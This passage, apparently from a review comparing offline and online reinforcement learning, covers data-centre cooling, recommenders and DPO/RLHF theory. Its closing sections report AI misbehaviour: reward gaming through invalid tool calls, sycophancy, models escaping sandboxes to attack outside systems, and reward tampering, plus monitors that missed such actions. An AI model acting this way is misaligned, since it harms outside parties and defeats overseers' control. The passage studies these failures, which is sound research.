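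The temperature penalty starts below the limit. With temperatures in degrees, the logarithm is 0.13 two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 two degrees above it. This encourages a safety margin but does not rule out overheating, because a large enough energy saving could still outweigh the penalty.

Zhan and colleagues based their learning algorithm on TD3+BC and added a model of how heat moves through the room. The model assumes that the basic laws of physics work the same forwards and backwards in time. Adding this model helps the policy generalize from a small log.

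Before launch, the team estimated the policies' performance from logged data and inspected their proposed commands without letting them control the units. The team also averaged each command with the previous four. This prevents sudden jumps, but it also means a necessary change takes 20 minutes to reach full effect, because the policies issue a command every five minutes.

The operator then deployed the policy in stages. At first the policy controlled four of the 10 or 11 units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. After good results, the operator let it control six, and finally all of them. The experiments ran from January to December 2024 and totalled more than 2,000 hours, including 14 days of continuous control of four units.

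Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21% with no violations of the temperature limits. The savings apply to the cooling units inside the rooms, excluding the chillers that supply their cold water, and equal about 1% of the servers' energy use. In two short comparisons, the water supply's temperature and pump speed stayed stable, which suggests that the policy did not simply shift energy use elsewhere. However, the main comparison is between conventional control in May and full control by the policy in October and November, and the full-control results cover only 24 hours in one room and 55 hours in the other.

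The safety record is encouraging but short. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one per 670 hours, or 13 a year. To show a rate below one a year, the operator would need about three years without a violation. During the earlier stages, the conventionally controlled units could also have compensated for some of the policy's mistakes. This made the trial safer, but it means those stages provide less evidence about how safe the policy is with full control.

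Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with other methods on a separate installation of 22 servers and one cooling unit, where overheating would not affect customers. Each method ran for six hours at each of three workloads. CQL used little energy but performed poorly on temperature safety. It is designed to be cautious about actions that are rare in the log, but a common action can still be too weak to cool the room.

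*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. The trials cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at another. The difficulties included evaluating policies, learning from offline data and staying within limits.

Published successes probably give too favourable a picture. The data-centre operator helped fund the research by Zhan and colleagues, and some of its staff appear to be among the co-authors. This is common in industrial research, but it gives both sides a reason to prefer good news. A company whose trial overheated its servers has little reason to publish the result, so accidents may go unreported. Even prominent successes can be hard to check. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics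 faulted Google's well-known claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

### Starting up a plant and running a robot

Steady cooling produces plenty of routine data, but some industrial tasks are rare and risky. Starting a chemical reactor or switching a paper machine to a different product often depends on a few experienced operators, many of whom are retiring. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) propose learning these tasks from records of past startups and product changes.

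HOFLON trains two models offline. One estimates Q-values, and the other learns which combinations of conditions and actions are typical of the logged data. At each step during use, the controller searches for the action that best balances a high Q-value, closeness to the logged data and a small change from the previous action. MOPO and MOReL do not check closeness to the data during use. HOFLON's check is a penalty rather than a strict limit, so a sufficiently overestimated Q-value could override it.

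Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON on a reactor start-up and a change of paper grade. On average, it did better than both IQL and the best transition in the historical data. They call these tests industrial case studies, but that doesn't necessarily mean the controller ran a working plant, so the results are not evidence of safe operation in the way the data-centre trial is.

Robots are easier to test on real equipment because a person can stand by to stop or reset them. In their robot-arm experiments, Li, Lei and colleagues counted the failures that required someone to step in. These counts matter because a success rate alone does not show how much help a robot received. If a robot completes 95 of 100 tasks but needs help with 20 of them, it completes only 75 alone.

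### Recommending items that the log has never seen

Recommendation systems constantly receive new songs, films and products, and the log has no data on how people respond to them. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) studied how to introduce new items without making the service much worse. They define safety as keeping the average reward, such as the share of recommendations that users like, above a threshold with high probability.

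Their first method, Safe OPG, checks the policy during training with a lower bound developed by Thomas and colleagues, which is calculated by reweighting logged rewards. They tested it in a simulation based on a million film ratings, with 800 films in the log and 200 new ones. The new policy had to earn at least 95% of the existing policy's average reward. Safe OPG almost always met this threshold, while methods without the check, including one based on CQL, often fell well below it.

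However, Safe OPG hardly ever recommended the new films, because its bound includes only rewards in the log and so counts every recommendation of a new item as earning nothing. If a policy shows new items a fraction $x$ of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its estimated reward is $(1-x)$ times the old one. Keeping the estimate above 95% of the old reward limits $x$ to 5%, even with unlimited data. With limited data, the allowance for statistical error uses up some or all of this 5%.

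A policy that earns more on familiar items can show more new ones. If it earns 10% more, the condition becomes $1.1(1-x) \ge 0.95$, and $x$ can be as high as about 14%. The second method, DEPSUE, uses this surplus over a small number of releases. Each release must meet the safety requirement, but when earlier releases have done better than required, the next one can be less cautious and show more new items. The new records also show how users respond to those items, so later estimates need not count the items as worthless.

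Kiyohara and colleagues report that, in tests on partly simulated and real-world data, DEPSUE explored new items without violating the safety requirement. In a live service, users would bear the risk, but a poor film recommendation does them little harm, and the company can withdraw it quickly. The requirement covers only average reward, so it could allow a few users to have a much worse experience, which is usually acceptable for films. A hospital that introduced a new drug this way would in effect be running a clinical trial, and it would need separate limits on serious harm to individual patients.

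## Language models trained on static text and preferences

Hospitals and data centres learn from logs for safety. Developers of language models also start with a fixed log, but mainly because so much text already exists. They can then train a model on new text it generates, since a bad attempt during training harms nobody. Researchers can therefore compare learning from a fixed log with learning from new attempts, and ask whether staying close to human records keeps a model's behaviour safe.

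### Next-token prediction as behaviour cloning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the terms of reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible tokens. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) defines behaviour cloning as minimizing

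$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

over a fixed record $D$ of an expert's actions. Next-token training minimizes the same quantity, with the writers of the text in place of the expert. If the next word in the text is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11.

The people who wrote the training text had many different aims, so a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce their errors and bad intentions along with their knowledge. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, which is also behaviour cloning, but on a smaller set of good answers.

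The cloning loss also penalizes a model only slightly for leaving some probability on actions that no writer would take. Suppose the writers never take a certain action in some state, and the model gives it a probability of 1%. Training in effect minimizes the KL divergence from the writers to the model, and this mistake adds only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The divergence from the model to the writers, however, is infinite, because the model sometimes does what the writers never do.

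### Direct preference optimization

Cloning trains a language model to produce common answers, whether or not they are good. To correct this, developers ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then writes new answers and learns to raise their scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

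Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains directly on the recorded comparisons. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four-step derivation.

1. Assume that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with a probability that depends only on the difference in reward. Here $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

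$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

2. Write down the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The best policy has the same form as under ANCHOR's penalty, with the reward in place of the Q-value. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

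$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

3. Solve this equation for the reward.

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

4. Put this reward into the formula from step 1. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Training then minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

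The constant $\beta$ has a large effect on the trained policy. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and people prefer the first in three comparisons out of four. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss is smallest when the policy gives the first answer three times as often as the second. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ratio is $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of offline learning because the model never generates answers during training. DPO has no Bellman update, so errors can't build up from step to step as they do in Q-learning. But the model still has to assign some probability to answers that don't appear in the preference data.

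### Exploration inside the computer

When a language model trains online, it explores by writing answers it may never have written before. A program scores and discards these answers, usually without anyone reading them, so a false medical answer at this stage does no more damage than a lost point in a video game. Developers choose DPO mostly because it is simpler and cheaper than RLHF.

Text that a model generates can have outside effects when something acts on it. For their programming tasks, Xu and colleagues ran the model's programs against test cases during training, so each sampled program also acted on a computer. Running a short test program in isolation can contain its effects. But a model that sends messages to real people or controls outside services while it trains is exploring in the real world, with the risks that offline learning is meant to avoid.

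"Online" also has a narrower meaning here than in robotics. When a robot tries an action and falls, the fall is a real outcome. In most RLHF, a reward model trained on the old human comparisons scores the new answers, without any new human judgment. The reward model can be wrong about unfamiliar answers, so extrapolation error can occur there too.

### Controlled comparisons

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether online training still has an advantage when both methods depend on the same human judgments. The experiments used four public datasets of compared answers. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the human judges and relabelled all the comparisons. The offline method trained a policy directly on these labels. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model,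 which then labelled pairs of new answers from the policy. Both methods used the same loss function, a relative of DPO, and the main policies had 770 million parameters.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally beat a fixed opponent more often than the offline policies did, and their best win rates were higher on every dataset. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Researchers call this over-optimization, meaning that the policy keeps improving on its training objective after its actual performance has stopped improving.

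Tang and colleagues then tried to explain the gap:

- More varied answers: they saved everything an online policy had written and trained an offline policy on it in random order. This helped little overall, although it came close to online results on the dataset of chat comparisons. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data seem to help most when they resemble what the policy would write at that moment.
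- Better answers: a log written by the finished online policy improved the offline policy only slightly.
- Better judgment: offline policies became better at telling which of two logged answers had won, with an accuracy of 60% to 70%. Online policies stayed below 50% but wrote better answers.
- Larger models: with policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap shrank slowly but did not close.

In the most useful offline logs, at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. The comparison, if anything, favored offline training, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it and only one for the online method. However, they used the large preference model for both the labels and the final evaluation, so the experiment does not show which answers people would prefer.

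Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on safety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to put safety before helpfulness, and separate evaluation models scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to a published model, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after cloning safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
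| The same, using only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Training on a carefully matched fixed log made nearly all answers safe, so offline preference training can work for a narrow goal. Only PPO produced answers that were safe and also scored high for helpfulness.

The difference was larger in competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues used a model with 34 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while repeated rounds of DPO lowered it to 3.2%. DPO on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs lowered it to zero, and the model produced many meaningless fragments of code. Exact feedback from test cases, which the fixed set could not provide for new programs, does not alone explain PPO's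 advantage, because the repeated rounds of DPO used the same test cases and still made the model worse. PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in another programming test, an untuned version cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while the tuned version raised it to 44.4%.

These experiments do not show how often a model has to generate new data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this frequency in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, starting from a model with 8 billion parameters. A copy of the model generated the training answers, and the researchers replaced the copy with the latest version after a set number of training steps. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the answers to general requests taken from recorded ChatGPT conversations. The table also includes GRPO, an online method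 that generates a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval (requests) | Arena-Hard (requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new copy every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new copy every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
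| DPO, new copy every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, copying the model every 100 steps worked as well as copying it every step. On general requests, copying every 100 steps was too unstable to use. Copying every ten steps closed 95% of the gap between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval but only 39% on Arena-Hard, where copying every five steps closed 95%. Partly online training therefore recovers most of the benefit of online training, although how often the model must be copied depends on the task. The study used only one starting model, which is small by 2026 standards.

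Between replacements, the copy is a frozen policy that produces a log for the learner to train on. A hospital would follow a similar schedule if it kept its policy fixed while collecting records, then retrained it on them. But training on general requests ran for 1,500 steps, so replacing the copy every ten steps meant up to 150 rounds of data collection. These rounds take computing time for a language model, but a hospital would have to treat patients in every one.

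Online training also gave the model more opportunity to exploit its reward. The reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so answers to general requests tended to get longer. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing the final models. Online training on general requests alone reduced the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. The reward could not reflect this loss because it did not measure mathematical correctness.

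### Answers that nobody compared

A simple case from Xu and colleagues shows how DPO can go wrong offline. The reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The preference data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for these two answers, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is smallest whenever $b$ is 0. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore has the same loss as one that always gives the first. RLHF would rule out the first of these policies because the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

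Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that the problem remains even when DPO learns the rewards of the logged answers almost perfectly. If the average squared error on answers from the reference model is $\varepsilon$, the policy in their example can still put a probability of

$$1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

on the missing answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001 and $\beta$ at 0.1, this is 9.5%. DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but in training it applies that penalty only to answers in the log.

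Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stays below some constant for every policy and every answer. This is a form of all-policy concentrability, and it is unrealistic for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ answers of 50 tokens, and as in the 20-choice task, the constant must be at least the number of possible answers.

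RLHF needs a limit on the ratio only for policies near the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, and its shortfall is at most proportional to this local limit times the square root of the reward model's error. But the local limit can also be very large. With $R'$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL divergence can be as high as 20 nats, so a policy could always give an answer that the reference model gives once in $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, attempts. The theorem therefore separates the two methods but guarantees little about either in practice.

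Coverage does not fully explain the results of Tang and colleagues either, because their shuffled log contained everything the online policy had written. New samples also let the algorithm measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point on the answers it now gives. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the logged comparisons and a KL penalty to new, unscored answers. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence from the starting model was 49 instead of 69.

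An online learner still depends on what its starting model can already do. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers are wrong, because none of them scores above the average, and the online version of DPO skips such a prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half of the mathematics prompts during training because the answers were all right or all wrong. If a model writes eight answers per prompt and each has a 10% chance of being right, at least one will be right 57% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, at least one will be right only 0.8% of the time.

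Xu and colleagues took a correct program from the dataset when their model found none. Without such help, easy exploration mostly strengthens what the starting model already does occasionally. It can also narrow the range of what the model produces. During mathematics training, Lanchantin and colleagues saw the model's next-token predictions become much less varied in every online and partly online version.

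### A stronger penalty for rare answers

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a model near its reference, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that it is too weak to prevent over-optimization. They measure coverage with an average ratio instead of the largest one:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

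Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference model, a quantity that also determines CQL's penalty for departing from logged behaviour. The table compares this divergence with KL divergence for a policy that always gives one particular answer. The last column shows the largest possible average error in the policy's estimated reward if the average squared error under the reference model is 0.0001.

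| How often the reference model gives the answer | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 | 10 |

The possible error is $\sqrt{0.0001 \times C^\pi}$, so it grows with the chi-squared divergence. Between the last two rows, the error grows more than thirtyfold, but the KL penalty only doubles. A chi-squared penalty therefore works as a form of pessimism.

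Huang and colleagues build this into a variant of DPO called χPO, which changes one line of the program by replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with a function that grows faster. They prove that χPO, like earlier pessimistic methods, needs the logged data to cover only one good policy, and that the trained model will never be much worse than the reference model. The proof assumes that each answer has a single reward that explains people's choices, as in step 1 of the DPO derivation. They also show that without this assumption, no algorithm can have a guarantee based on covering a single policy.

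This suggests that over-optimization is caused partly by the algorithms and not only by a lack of information in the log. However, a chi-squared penalty only discourages departures from the reference model, so it does nothing to discourage harmful answers that the reference model often gives.

### Does staying close to a cloned model make an agent safe?

Developers also use the KL penalty as a safety measure, reasoning that a policy close to a model of people should not do terrible things that people would never do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this fails when the agent is capable and its reward is flawed, because the penalty keeps the agent close to the cloned model and not to the people it was trained to imitate. In the earlier example, a policy identical to the clone would have a KL penalty of zero, but 1% of the time it would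 do something that no person ever did.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that could have produced the human record and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. For any program that fits the record, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event occurs for the first time, and then pursues the highest reward. The variant is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe.
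2. Before the event, the program and its variant make the same predictions. No amount of data can reduce the variant's weight relative to the original.
3. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore has to give some probability to the variant's behaviour, even if no human would ever act that way.
4. The agent can then copy the variant. The cost in KL divergence depends on the variant's extra length and not on how long the agent goes on behaving this way.

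If the extra length were 20 bits, the variant would have at least about a millionth of the original's weight, and the switch would require at most 13.9 nats in total. A real variant would need more bits. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

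They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and the agent played a teacher. A small sentiment model judged the tone of the student's replies, and the agent earned a reward for positive tone. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

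The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and mutual silence produced many such replies. It used most of its KL budget early to establish the silence, after which the original model predicted more silence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

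A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to routinely do what the original model would do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. Averaged over the whole transcript, 10 nats is only about 0.04 per token. Longer conversations with the same total budget lower this average, but the share of empty replies did not fall. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. The DPO and HyPO policies in Song and colleagues' summarization experiments had divergences of 27 to 69, well above both budgets, although the tasks are different.

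The experiment supports only part of the argument. As the theory predicts, the agent made a simple behaviour, silence, much more common. But silence scored well because of a peculiarity in the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm that near-optimal strategies are generally simple, and that their theorem describes an idealized learner that nobody can build. Real language models may give much less weight to strange behaviour in new situations, or may be unable to find it.

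A very high score would be harmless if the reward truly reflected what people want, but developers add the penalty because they do not trust the reward. They can also stop training when quality starts to fall, as it did at high divergence in the experiments of Tang and colleagues. Stopping early works for gradual decline, but it offers little protection against a policy that behaves well in every test and changes only when something new happens.

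Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the cautious imitator gives it 0, while an equally weighted average would give it 0.01. No policy with a finite KL divergence from the cautious imitator can take that action. If the set includes the true demonstrator, a policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator is no greater than its KL divergence from the cautious imitator.

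The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. In theory these requests become rare. But nobody has a practical way to build this imitator for language, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a group of separately trained models when a mistake could be catastrophic.

### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

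Even a perfect clone can misjudge a situation, because it treats its own actions as if an expert had chosen them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues analysed this problem in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021).

Suppose a faulty machine needs an engineer to close either valve A or valve B, and each is correct half the time. Experienced engineers can hear which valve is at fault and choose correctly 99% of the time. A gauge then indicates which valve was correct, but it is wrong 10% of the time. The log contains the engineers' choices and the gauge readings, but not the sound.

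In this log, when an engineer closes A and the gauge indicates B, the engineer is right 92% of the time, so a model trained on the log learns to ignore the gauge in such cases. But the model cannot hear the machine, so its own choice of A is a guess. When the gauge then indicates B, A is correct only 10% of the time, yet the model still keeps A closed with 92% confidence. A language model can make the same mistake with text. If it guesses a diagnosis, the text looks like the work of a doctor who had a reason for it, and the model may go on to explain away contradictory test results.

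A larger log from the same engineers would only confirm the pattern, and a KL penalty would keep the model close to it. *Shaking the Foundations* proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that its choice of action is not evidence about facts it could not observe. Records of the model's own guesses and their results would also show that its choice of valve predicts nothing, but the model would have to operate the machine to produce them.

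## Language models that learn and act with tools and users

A language model can learn the consequences of its own choices only by acting and observing the results. Developers now make this possible after pretraining by giving the model tools, such as a web browser or a command-line terminal, and rewarding it for completing tasks. The model's output therefore has effects during training.

### Practice on real software

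Developers call each practice task an environment. It combines an instruction, an isolated computer called a sandbox, and a grader, which may be a program or another model. Training on a programming task goes roughly as follows:

1. The model receives a request, such as fixing a bug, and a copy of the code.
2. It writes a command. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command.
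3. When the model stops, the grader scores the result, for example by running tests.
4. The training algorithm compares many attempts and makes the actions in the high-scoring ones more likely.

This is online reinforcement learning, and the model explores whenever it issues a command whose result it can't predict. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes one example. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, applied reinforcement learning to an openly available pretrained model in environments that mimic users' computers. Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that the environments have to be realistic because the model can sometimes detect a fake one.

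Like a robot simulator, a sandbox is meant to let an agent explore without causing real harm, but it is harder to isolate. A simulated robot's actions affect only the simulation, whereas a sandbox runs real software, and the commands that work inside it also work on other people's computers. If the developers overlook an internet connection, an exploratory action can reach those computers.

### Learning from live users

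Cursor also trains on real users, because people are harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company does this with its coding model, Composer, after first using the method on Tab, its code-completion model. While people use the current version, the company records signs of satisfaction, such as whether an edit stays in the code. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the model and runs automatic tests before releasing the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release four or five versions a day.

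This approach fine-tunes the model online during deployment, and the product's users bear the risk of exploration. In comparisons between versions, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The team gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable these small gains are.

Composer also learned to cheat by deliberately making invalid tool calls, because the company originally discarded any attempt that contained one. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. A genuine attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded one carries no penalty, so the model does better by making an invalid call. This continued until the company began to count invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead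 of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with here than in a simulator, because users who want to get work done will notice. That is plausible for a tool that stops editing, but less so for a fault that users enjoy or one that takes months to surface, such as a security hole in the code. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Offline tests and small trials with users had looked good. They missed the problem partly because people tend to like flattery, so the harm occurred once the update was deployed.

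### Incidents and pauses in 2026

The clearest case of harm during online training dates from 20 September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access and that the company paused training of its most capable models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task. The direct damage was probably small, but the model had acted outside its sandbox while it was still learning. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access and used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in the new barriers.

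OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This was its second pause in two months. One reason was that in July, models under evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar pause, in which the company stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. Some were still closed at the end of August. The immediate cause was again evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An evaluation falls between online training and deployment because the model acts but does not learn from the results. It resembles the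 trial runs that offline RL researchers use to choose a policy.

Anthropic had already found problems in its training process. In February, it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and padding its answers with caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Developers can undo this kind of harm by returning to an earlier version of the model, as long as the harm has not spread beyond the computer. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use.

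Other problems appeared only when people used the models. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had pursued misaligned actions during long internal sessions. Before returning it to use, the company replayed some of those sessions with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In September, the company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorized scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult.

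### Delayed risk, poor containment or harmful persistence?

These cases give some support to the view that static training only postponed the risk. Pretraining on text harms no outside system because the model takes no actions, and the first trials with real consequences come later. But developers would not avoid those trials by skipping online training if they still gave the pretrained model its tools at deployment. Practice in a sandbox at least gives developers a chance to find faults before customers do.

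Another explanation is faulty containment. Anthropic later assessed four incidents, all in evaluations by the same outside partner, and concluded that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models had been incorrectly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic had first called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models described the real internet as a simulation. It now regrets relying so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

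Anthropic tested those statements by editing the evidence in the original records and rerunning the models from those points. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when the evidence made a simulation less likely, and stopped only when the evidence unambiguously ruled one out. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It was much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Poor containment therefore explains how the actions reached outsiders, but not why the models were willing to take them. OpenAI likewise concludes from the July incident that alignment matters as well as security.

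These incidents look more like the pursuit of a goal than exploratory errors. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the models kept working on their assigned task. The incidents fit the concern that Amodei and colleagues raised in 2016 about agents that follow a bad plan over many steps. A pessimistic penalty on unfamiliar actions would probably not have helped much, because many of the individual steps are routine in security work.

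Exploration may still have helped to produce this persistence. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulated tests, the model then tried to leave its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public models, did not behave as badly. This comparison makes the evidence stronger than an incident, although another language model simulated all the results of the model's actions.

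Offline training would not necessarily have been safe. A learner trained on a log of the same attempts and scores would also learn to prefer cheating, because cheating earned the highest rewards. An online learner can also find cheats that nobody has recorded. Neither laboratory has published a comparison of the two methods on the same tasks. The evidence linking reinforcement learning to the real incidents is also incomplete. In Anthropic's later assessment, the tendency to explain away evidence that an environment was real did not increase during reinforcement learning, and the company could not find a single cause for it.

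### How often does this happen?

The available counts imply very different rates. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of evaluations in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. A wider search of about 481 million records, including training environments, found four incidents involving seven runs, or one run in about 69 million, and nothing else of similar severity.

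In most of those records, the model had no opportunity to do harm, so neither figure measures how likely it is to do harm when it has one. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems either.

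The counts also depend on who looks and how well. Anthropic took about three months to detect an April incident, then the earliest known, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. In August, the company found an earlier one from January. One type of monitor it tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, The Straits Times reports, but a developer that searches harder will find more incidents even if its models behave no worse.

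To measure how online learning affects safety, researchers would need to compare how many harmful actions models with and without it take in the same environments. Incident reports lack this comparison, so they show that these failures can happen, and sometimes how, but not whether one training method is safer than another.

### Treating training as a hazard

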